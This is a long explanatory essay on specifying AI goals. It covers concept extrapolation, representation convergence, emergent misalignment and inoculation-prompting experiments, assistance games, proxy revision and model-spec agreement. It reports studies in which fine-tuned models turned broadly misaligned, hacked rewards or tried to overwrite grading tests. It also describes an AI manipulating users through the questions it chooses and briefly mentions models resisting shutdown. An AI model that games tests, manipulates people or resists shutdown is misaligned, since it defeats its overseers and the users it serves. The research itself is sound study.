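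One reviewer of the post suggests starting from a loose version of the person's own model. Every hypothesis the AI system considers would have to come with a map back to that version, so that her values would be defined under each one. This map resembles de Blanc's, except that the programmers build it in from the start. But the loose version never changes, so the proposal seems better suited to someone who learns more about the world while keeping her basic concepts than to someone who gives those concepts up.

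### Natural abstractions

Wentworth thinks trees are less of a problem than ghosts. The pattern we call "tree" recurs all over the Earth, and looking at one tree helps predict what others are like. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern. On the *natural abstractions* view, many concepts are like this, and different learners tend to arrive at them because of how the world is organised.

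The classic reason for doubt comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit", and nothing the speaker does can rule out any of these meanings. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, reply that in practice babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word.

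Their paper proves when one agent can be certain that another's concepts contain its own. Alice and Bob are now two learners who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, *X*₁ gives you no further information about *X*₂.
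- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Temperature meets both conditions. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe the molecules in two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium, you can find the temperature from either part, and once you know it, the details of one part don't help you predict the details of the other.

Suppose Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part holds because everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Alice can recover her variable from either set, so it is part of what they have in common. The "only if" part holds because Bob is free to use *X*₁ itself as his variable. Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so she must be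 able to recover her variable from *X*₁, and the same goes for *X*₂. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

Natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Having smallpox is probably close to one, because a doctor could identify the disease fairly reliably from either the rash or a laboratory test. General health seems much further from one. A doctor who examines only a runner's knees can't tell whether her heart is strong or whether she is depressed, so redundancy fails. An AI system might still learn what people mean by "healthy", but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

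### Whether different networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is the default outcome in practice, based partly on evidence from neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

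Later work has weakened this. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which large networks can look alike by chance. Wider networks use more numbers for each input, which raises several common similarity scores even for unrelated representations. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which can be higher by chance in deeper networks because there are more pairs. To correct for both, they shuffle the inputs, so that one network's representation of a dog might be paired with another's representation of a boat. They then count only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produce.

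After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs. Networks still overlapped in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours, even when a vision network was compared with a language network. Chance adds little to this overlap. If you compare each input's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,001 inputs, two unrelated networks will share about 1% of them, however wide the networks are. But the distances between neighbours didn't match across networks.

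*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports evidence against a stronger kind of convergence. It compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On CKA, a common similarity score, untrained models with random settings scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. Apparently, training made the models less alike and much of their similarity came from their shared design. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable without correction, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The paper concludes that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently.

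Whether networks converge also depends on the definition of convergence, much as METR's time horizon depended on the definition of success. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that earlier papers reached different verdicts because they used different criteria for matching representations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on others. An AI system may meet new kinds of case, and its agreement with us on familiar ones would not show that it will classify the new ones as we would.

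A similar arrangement doesn't prove a shared meaning either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the debate to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network state occurs for every picture of a cat and also for pictures of a few small dogs, it might mean "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "cat or small dog" and always be right.

There is reasonable evidence that different networks agree about which things resemble each other. This agreement would help an AI system learn a concept like "tree". It helps less where people agree on the resemblances but disagree about where a concept's boundary lies, as with the angry letter.

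### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, assumes that concepts will sometimes break down. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, he treats "happiness" as a label for a bundle of features that usually occur together, such as smiling, feeling content and saying "I am happy" in surveys. When these features no longer occur together, the concept *splinters*, and a reward based on it may splinter too.

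In his main example, people finish a conversation with an AI system by clicking either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". The system's reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Later, the system learns that the people who click "happy" nearly always smile. This makes no practical difference until it encounters people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. The two reward functions that fit its training data, one based on clicks and the other on smiles, then recommend different behaviour.

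Armstrong proposes a way to detect this. The system gives each candidate reward function a weight, which is higher if the candidate fits the data and is simple. It calculates the best score it could get on each candidate by pursuing that one alone, and takes the weighted average. It then subtracts the best score it could get on the weighted mixture. Suppose clicks and smiles each have a weight of one half and a maximum score of 10. If one way of behaving would earn 10 on both, the difference is 10 − 10 = 0, and the two candidates do not conflict. If every point gained on one means a point lost on the other, the mixture can never be worth more than 5, so the difference is 10 − 5 = 5 and the reward has splintered badly.

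*Concept extrapolation* means trying to extend a concept to new cases. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that an old concept may have one natural successor or several. The everyday idea of "hot" has at least two, the physicist's definition of temperature and the feeling of heat. The ancient elements of air and fire have no clear successor in modern physics, though the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds.

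His company built a test in which pictures of smiling people have "happy" written on them and pictures of unsmiling people have "sad". The system then receives pictures where the word and the face don't match, and it has to produce more than one candidate for what the original labels referred to. The original pictures aren't enough to determine how many candidates are worth considering, because every curve of a mouth or a letter could, in theory, explain the labels. The system uses the new pictures to learn which of these features can occur separately.

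Armstrong suggests several ways to proceed once there are competing candidates. People can ask why they valued the old concept. If they valued happiness as an inner state, they should choose the candidate based on the feeling rather than the one based on smiling. They can also appeal to more general preferences, such as consistency or respect for individuals. The system can ask them about cases where the candidates differ. Or it can be conservative and look for an outcome that does fairly well on all of them, as the balanced state did in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. This last option fails if one candidate is the exact opposite of another, because no outcome can then do well on both.

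Asking people has a more serious weakness. If the system can predict that one honest-looking question will lead them to endorse the first candidate and another will lead them to endorse the second, it can choose its own goal by choosing the question, and get people to approve it. Armstrong would train the system on examples of manipulative and non-manipulative questions, but he accepts that a sufficiently capable system could predict and steer that training too. He thinks people would then have nothing left to teach it.

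### If concepts partly make the goal

If the partial version of the constitutive claim is right and some outcomes are in *U*, the set a goal leaves open, then some replies to the pointers problem work better than others.

Natural abstractions would still help an AI system learn what people's concepts already settle, which is valuable because it includes the clear successes in *S* and the clear failures in *F*. But a system that acquired exactly our concept of helpfulness would also acquire its gaps. Even perfect convergence wouldn't settle the case of the angry letter, because our own concept doesn't settle it.

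De Blanc's procedure fills gaps, as when it gave the middle cell a utility of one half. If the instrumental view is right and the programmers had a definite aim, that number could be a good or bad estimate of it. If the case was in *U*, there was nothing to estimate, and the number would be a new choice that the procedure's users might mistake for a translation of the original goal.

Concept extrapolation handles such differences and changes best, because Armstrong doesn't assume that there is "a true essence of human value". He expects a concept to have several acceptable successors and wants the system to keep considering them. His favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he calls a successful extrapolation while admitting that it may contradict what the writers intended. Many of them would have put women voting in *F*, so the extrapolation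 did more than fill a gap. The people who now judge it a success have also grown up with the newer concept. One can still defend it with reasons the writers could have accepted, such as the lack of any relevant difference between men and women.

But the constitutive claim changes the role of people's answers when the system asks for advice. If people have a hidden but definite goal, their answers are evidence about it, and a leading question produces misleading evidence. For a case in *U*, the answer helps to make the goal, so two questions could lead to different goals without either misleading anyone, just as visiting the farm before the Latin school might have led the parents to a different idea of education. A system trained to avoid deceptive questions could still determine the outcome by choosing which honest question to ask first.

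Concept extrapolation is also largely unproven. Armstrong said in 2022 that no theory shows it must succeed or must fail, and that researchers would have to find out by trying. His own experiments used image classification, where people can easily see that the candidate concepts are a face and a printed word.

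## Whether describing a task differently changes what a model learns to pursue

In Armstrong's image test, every smiling face also had "happy" written on it, so the training pictures fitted two concepts. The examples that companies use to train language models can be ambiguous in the same way. A model trained to write code with a security hole might be learning to harm people or to supply a teacher with the bad examples she asked for, and the code could be identical in both cases.

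The claim that using a concept changes what someone comes to want is easier to test cleanly in language models than in people. A woman who buys a step counter usually walks more, so if her goals change, the cause might be the walking rather than the counting. With a language model, researchers can keep the practised responses the same word for word and change only the text that comes before them. They do this through *fine-tuning*, which trains a working model further on pairs of prompts and responses, making each response more probable after its prompt. Then they ask the differently trained copies the same new questions. The answers reveal a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain prompts, which may or may not amount to a goal.

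### The same insecure code, with and without a reason

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests a comparison that Betley and others published in 2025. In the 2025 study, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code that the users in the training examples hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, and about 20% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

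The researchers also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the assistant's behaviour in the teaching examples could be explained without assuming bad intentions.

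The two insecure datasets differ in more than description. Writing flawed code helps a teacher who asked for it but harms a customer who gets the same code hidden in his app, so the act itself is different. To isolate the effect of the description, researchers would need to keep the user's request the same as well as the code.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) left the requests and answers unchanged and added only a short system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. During training, this prompt asked for the trait that the researchers *didn't* want. They removed the prompt when they tested the model.

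In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new questions, though it still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model almost never used capitals but still often used Spanish.

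They then tried the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The first was the insecure code, the second contained *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the user intended, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and those below 50 counted as misaligned. The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three datasets. But the models still wrote insecure code, hacked simple tasks and expressed odd tastes when the prompt was absent, so they had learned the narrow behaviour without most of the broader malice.

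The content of the prompt mattered. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error worked well, but a placebo with almost the same wording and no mention of errors didn't.

Tan and colleagues think inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising. When a model gives probability *p* to a word in a training answer, training penalises it by −log *p*. If the model gives the word a 1% chance, the penalty is about 4.6, but if a prompt has raised the chance to 50%, the penalty is about 0.7. The smaller penalty creates less pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

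They tested part of this explanation by training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to speak German when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same German training made it speak German as Bob too, so the Alice prompt confined the change only when the model already associated Alice with German.

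In another experiment, the prompt's meaning seemed to matter less. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10% before training. Adding a prompt about loving owls during training prevented the increase, but so did a prompt about *hating* owls, while a prompt about loving birds didn't. The researchers suspect that training on the numbers made the word "owl" more prominent in the model, which isn't quite the same as teaching it to prefer owls.

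### Four further tests

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, discovered the same technique independently. They put the instruction in the user's message and checked whether models could still learn something useful from flawed examples. Their four tests used different models:

- Qwen2-7B learned to program from answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result.
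- Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which only reviews mentioning ambience had high ratings.
- Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user was always right, which also taught it to agree with wrong answers.
- Another copy of Qwen2-7B learned to write persuasive replies from Reddit comments that were also toxic.

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings. In the programming test, two of the four prompts with instructions to hard-code led the model to produce more correct solutions than it had before training, although every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

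Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the cases where the researchers could measure this. That fits the idea that inoculation makes training less surprising. The programming test is harder to explain this way, because the prompts protected Qwen2-7B even though none of them made the original model hack at all. Wording also mattered. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

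Short prompts may be enough only for simple traits. One of Tan's co-authors later tried them on more realistic reward hacks and found they did little. Only a long prompt, similar to the instructions used to generate the hacks, removed the misalignment.

### Descriptions without any examples

All these experiments gave the model examples of the behaviour, but *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, used only descriptions. The researchers generated two large collections of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. In one, Claude often hacks its rewards, while in the other it never does and tries to do what users intend. Both collections mention reward hacking about equally often, so the mentions alone are unlikely to explain a difference in results.

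They trained several models on each collection, then gave them tasks that encouraged hacking, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. A classifier checked whether each response was a hack and whether the model's private reasoning was about getting reward. The table gives the percentages for the largest model in one series and for a version of Claude Haiku.

| Measure | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
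|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hacks, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The rate roughly doubled in these two models when the documents said that Claude hacks, although it did not increase in one other model in the series. Documents saying that Claude never hacks reduced hacking but slightly increased talk of reward. Hu and colleagues think talk of reward increased because some of those documents said that following the user's intentions was the best way to maximise reward.

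Blatant cheating was much rarer. After some further training that rewarded only the format of answers, Haiku tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases if it had been trained on the text describing Claude as hacking, and in 0.02% if it had been trained on neither collection. More realistic training in helpfulness and honesty removed nearly all the increase in these attempts and left only small differences in milder hacking. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model would normally be trained on.

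The experiment shows that a description can change behaviour without any practice. But the documents described Claude rather than the tasks, so the model may have learned what Claude is like and acted that way. A new employee who hears that everyone at the firm pads their expenses might start to pad hers, whether or not she cares more about money than before.

### "Do this when told to"

The inoculation results have another possible explanation. A model trained to act maliciously after the words "You are a malicious, evil assistant" may learn to be malicious only after those words. That would explain why researchers find little malice when they remove the words. On this account, the model has learned the trait but shows it only under certain conditions, which some researchers call *conditionalization*.

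In February 2026, a group that included one of Tan's co-authors published replications of seven set-ups from the two inoculation papers. They added fixed prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a statement about which way Venus spins. In most set-ups, some of these prompts also reduced how much the model showed the trait when the prompts were absent, though in the test with Spanish and capitals they increased it. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. When the researchers rephrased the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that no fixed wording could act as a cue, the wanted trait largely returned in several set-ups, usually along with some of the unwanted one. They concluded that conditionalization explains part of the effect, but could not determine how much. Their results mostly come from smaller models and a single training run for each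 condition.

Tan and colleagues' own results contained a hint of this. After they inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against Spanish, it gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English when the test prompt told it to be a helpful assistant and be concise, but only 35% when the prompt left out the request to be concise. They also suggested that an inoculated model might learn to express the trait only when something in the context triggers it.

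Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley and Tan, looked for such triggers. They first tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. As in the original study, these models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% were. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note, so the note alone did not explain the effect.

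Next they inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code, using Tan's prompt about a malicious assistant. Misaligned answers reappeared under several system prompts, at rates of up to 31%. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking", and they did not have this effect on the original model.

The largest effect came from a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same formatting as those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers when tested without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the training prompt was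 restored. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very similar to it revived the persona.

These results support conditionalization, but not the simple version in which the model learns to do what it is told. The model seems to have learned to respond to prompts that resemble the training prompt, sometimes only in wording. If it had learned to obey, it would not turn malicious when told to seek the truth, or adopt a Hitler persona when told to avoid unexpected characters.

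Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and adds others tied to particular contexts, and that inoculation mainly reduces the general ones. Misalignment can also be mostly limited to particular contexts without any change in how the task is described. When insecure code made up 20% of GPT-4o's training data and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for the answers as Python code.

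### How much carries over

The theory in Wichers and colleagues' paper includes a ratio, *k*, that helps to compare the two explanations. It is the change in a trait under a neutral prompt divided by the change under the inoculation prompt, both relative to the model before training. *k* is close to 0 if the model shows what it learned only under the inoculation prompt, and 1 if everything it learned carries over to the neutral prompt.

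The theory then predicts that

change under the neutral prompt = *k* × (level in the training data − level the prompt already produces)

Suppose a trait has a score of 80 in the training data, and the original model scores 10 under a neutral prompt and 70 under the inoculation prompt. Training with the inoculation prompt only has to raise the score under that prompt by 10 points. If *k* is 1, the neutral score also rises by 10, to 20, whereas ordinary training would have raised it to 80. So inoculation can work well even when the whole increase carries over to the neutral prompt, because the model has less to learn.

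The researchers measured *k* for eight traits, such as playfulness and scepticism, in four fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini. It was consistently close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes, which counts against conditionalization as the full explanation for mild traits. The Hitler experiment supports conditionalization. The original model would probably almost never call itself Hitler under the roleplaying prompt, so nearly all of the change appeared with the prompt, and *k* is close to 0.

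Wichers and colleagues also tested whether inoculated models misbehave more than ordinarily trained ones when asked to. Qwen2.5-7B hacked more and the restaurant-review model relied more on ambience, but several other cases showed no significant difference, and the Reddit model was less toxic. These results are inconclusive because the comparison models had already learned the trait through ordinary training. A model that had learned to show the trait only when prompted could therefore behave much like them when asked.

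How researchers train the model matters too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that told it to do so. When they restored the prompt and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, but only 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included the reasoning behind them cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. (Removing the reasoning but keeping its empty markers still cut it to 6.3%, so the format may account for some of the improvement.)

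These differences may help explain why Anthropic has had more success. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers and reason before giving them. The tests didn't include the training prompt, so they don't rule out untested triggers for misalignment.

### What a changed disposition shows about a goal

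There is good evidence that the text around an example affects how far a model generalises from it. The placebo prompt, the Alice and Bob experiment and the unrelated prompts in Wichers and colleagues' tests all suggest that the meaning of this text often matters, not just its presence. This supports a version of the causal claim about dispositions, but it is weaker support for a claim about goals. A model that gives cruel answers to eight questions may have no aim that connects them. We would have better evidence of a goal if the model took different routes to the same harmful result when someone blocked the obvious one.

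None of the experiments supports the constitutive claim that a concept partly determines what would count as achieving a goal. Tan and colleagues scored every model by the same rubric, whatever prompt they had used in training. A prompt about Spanish changed how often the model spoke Spanish, but the same sentences counted as Spanish either way. The prompt about hating owls is an especially clear case of a merely causal effect, like the pill that makes someone love jazz. It prevented the model from learning to prefer owls even though it described that preference incorrectly.

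The teaching examples come closest to the constitutive claim, because the same code counts as help for one user and harm for another. But that is because the teacher asked for flawed code and the customer asked for a working app. Relabelling the code would not give either of them what they wanted.

An experiment that combined Hu and colleagues' documents with Betley's code could distinguish a change in what a model learns from a change in when it shows what it learned. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents explaining that an archive of flawed programs was written for security classes, and another on documents explaining that the same archive was written to sabotage its users. Both copies would then train on the same requests and code from the archive, with no prompt giving the code's purpose. Two more copies would train only on the documents, to show the documents' effect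 alone.

The researchers would then test all four copies on ordinary questions, questions that mention the archive, and questions that only resemble the training requests. The copies trained on the code would have seen the same cues in that training, so cues could not explain any difference between them. If the documents changed only when the model shows malice, the copy that read about classes should be less malicious on ordinary questions but just as malicious on some of the other questions. If the documents changed what it learned from the code, it should be less malicious on all three kinds of question, by more than the documents alone can explain. Even that result would not show whether either copy had a goal, so the researchers would also need tasks in which the model could cause the same harm in several ways.

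## Specifying an AI system's objective when the goal is not settled

Even if researchers ran that experiment and learned exactly how the text around an example affects what a model learns, a company that wants to train a helpful assistant would still have to decide what to count as help. A sorting program that crashes is in *F*, the clear failures, and so is a reply that talks someone into a dangerous decision. Other cases, like the reply to the man who wants to send his brother an angry letter, may be in *U*, the cases that the goal leaves open.

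The company could fix a definition of helpfulness and optimise it, keep the assistant uncertain about what each user wants, revise the measure during training, or write down principles and let the model interpret them. It could also combine these approaches, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o partly on ratings and published a Model Spec. But each approach assumes something different about the goal, and the differences matter most for the cases in *U*.

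### A definition fixed in advance

Fixing a definition of success works well for the parts of the job where the goal is settled, as it is in chess. If a user asks for a program that sorts lists, success means that for every list, the output contains the same items in the right order. This definition covers everything that sorting involves. A test on one known list is only a proxy, because a program can pass it by printing the expected answer.

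No such definition exists for helpfulness as a whole. A company can define a helpful reply as one that gets a thumbs-up, but then any flattery that users enjoy counts as a success. Even a small error in a fixed objective can matter a lot. In the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a slight reward for a means was enough to stop an agent from ever pursuing the end. An assistant that earned a little reward for every extra message might learn to keep people talking instead of solving their problems.

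A fixed definition also settles cases in *U* that nobody has looked at. If people with angry letters tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, agreeing becomes helpful by definition, which might be defensible but isn't something anyone at the company decided.

### A system that is unsure what the user wants

The second approach is to build a system that treats the goal as uncertain. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the same reward. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what both players do, and on θ, a set of numbers that describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. Because they share a reward, both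 gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so the programmers don't need to add a bonus for teaching or learning.

Suppose the man with the letter wants either comfort or frank advice, and the assistant thinks each is equally likely. The kind of reply he wants is worth 10 and the other kind is worth −10, so a guess is worth 0 on average. If asking him subtracts 1 and he answers truthfully, asking is worth 9. The assistant should guess instead of asking only when it is more than 95% sure which kind he wants, because a guess is then worth more than 9. A system with a fixed objective has no such reason to ask what its objective is.

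The assistant also has to infer what a person wants from what he says. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the assistant's conclusions depend on the person's whole policy, including what he would have done if he had wanted something else. For example, "Be honest with me" is evidence that he wants frank advice only if someone who wanted comfort would probably have said something different.

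Early studies of assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) increased this to about 10<sup>400</sup>, so a large number of possible goals does not necessarily rule out the approach. But the right goal is still fixed before the first move. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the goal parameter θ "static", and in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* the human knows the objective from the start.

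If the man hasn't decided what he wants, there may be no true θ for the assistant to find. He might say yes to "Would it help to have someone on your side?" but also to "Do you want to know how your brother will take this?" Under the rules of the game, either answer counts as strong evidence of what he wanted all along. The assistant could become 95% sure of a preference that its own question helped create. More questions might not reveal the mistake, because he now has the preference and reports it honestly.

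One possible fix is to let θ change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the human a new private θ in each round and measures success by comparing the players' reward with a fraction of what the best joint plan would have achieved in hindsight. But the sequence of θs is fixed before play starts, so the assistant cannot affect it. This suits someone who wants a recipe on Monday and a cover letter on Tuesday better than someone who decides what they want during the conversation.

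*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing preferences to be incomplete, meaning that a person can rank neither of two options above the other and still not find them equally good. This seems to describe the man better. If he valued comfort and frankness exactly equally, any small advantage, such as a shorter reply, would decide between them, but it might not if he hasn't ranked them.

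An assistant that recognised the gap could offer him both replies instead of guessing. But it would have to put one first, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from people's preferences, notes that the way choices appear on a screen affects which ones people prefer.

### Changing the proxy along the way

The third approach is to start with an incomplete measure and improve it during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when changing the proxy in this way would help. Their rule uses the sensitivity of each feature *i*:

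sensitivity of *i* = (∂*u*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*) / (∂*c*/∂*s<sub>i</sub>*)

A feature's sensitivity is how quickly true utility *u* rises as the feature increases, divided by how quickly the increase uses up the budget. People should give the system a proxy made of the most sensitive features, let it optimise for a short time, then recalculate the sensitivities and change the proxy if necessary.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each short step improves true utility if the system is *efficient*, meaning roughly that it takes resources from a missing feature only when it uses them for a measured one. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not stop them from changing the proxy. Without the efficiency assumption, the system might ruin a missing feature for a tiny gain in a measured one, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch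 the system off immediately.

We can apply the rule to their recommendation website, where true utility is the sum of four features whose squares can total at most 100. The sensitivity of a feature with value *s* is therefore 1/(2*s*). Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the system raises both equally and cuts the other two equally.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Sensitivity of the first pair | Sensitivity of the second pair | True utility |
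|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Proxy pushed further | 6 | 3.74 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 19.5 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.07 | 0 | 0.07 | no limit | 14.1 |

The same proxy helps until the third row and does harm afterwards. Designers who tracked the sensitivities would know to stop there, or to add diversity and well-being to the proxy if the system had already passed that point.

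The table also shows why Neth objects to the rule. We needed the values of all four features and the formula for true utility to fill it in, but the website's designers left well-being out of their proxy because it was so hard to measure. A system would also find it hard to hold an unmeasured feature constant, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger result requires.

If nobody has decided how much a user's comfort should count against his relationship with his brother, the sensitivities of these two features have no exact values to measure. But it may still be clear which feature is more sensitive. In Neth's example, beauty is more sensitive than happiness at the state (4, 2) as long as beauty counts for more than a quarter as much as happiness. People who choose different weights within that range can still agree to add beauty to the proxy next.

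Experiments on revising proxies can also assume a settled target. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests ways to fix a faulty reward function using comparisons between whole sequences of behaviour. The researchers generated these comparisons from a known correct reward function instead of asking people. This is a sensible way to check whether a method can recover an existing target, but it can't show what happens when the people making the comparisons are still working out what they want.

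Neth's weaker rule is to stop and look for a better proxy when things seem to be getting worse. To follow it, people only have to judge whether things are getting better or worse. OpenAI did something like this when it withdrew the April update, though its expert testers' unease had already given it a reason to stop before the launch.

The rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, because things may get worse from the start. The harm may also take time to appear. The man might be pleased with an agreeable reply in April and regret the letter at Christmas. People might also abandon a good proxy because something unrelated is making things worse. Neth adds that the rule requires AI systems to let people switch them off, and that there is some evidence of language models resisting shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role play.

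The proxy may also affect people's judgement. Someone who has talked to a flattering assistant every day for a year may report that it got worse after an update made it honest.

### Principles written in words

The fourth approach is to write principles in ordinary language, in a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec or what some developers call a *constitution*, and let the model interpret them. A phrase like "don't flatter the user" can cover replies that nobody listed in advance. But the people and models that apply it have to interpret it the same way.

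*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used three models to judge whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

Some of that agreement is luck, since two judges who flipped coins would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

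κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often two judges agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each finds a problem. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Claude and o3 would agree by chance about 50.6% of the time, so their kappa is about 0.34. For o3 and Gemini it is about 0.50. A version of kappa for all three judges came to 0.42.

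The researchers found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, not from carelessness. One dispute was over whether a model breaks the principle of being factual if it deliberately leaves out relevant information, which people could disagree about too. The study was a stress test, though, so the models may agree more often about ordinary requests.

*SpecEval* (2025) compared model judges with paid human raters, who judged 60 responses against the Model Spec. Each rater agreed with the model judges, on average, at least as well as with the other raters. The kappas looked low, which the researchers attributed to most responses being compliant. For example, if two judges each approve 95% of responses and agree on 92%, their kappa is only about 0.16. Sixty responses is a small sample, but the result suggests that the models' disagreements are not just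 due to poor reading.

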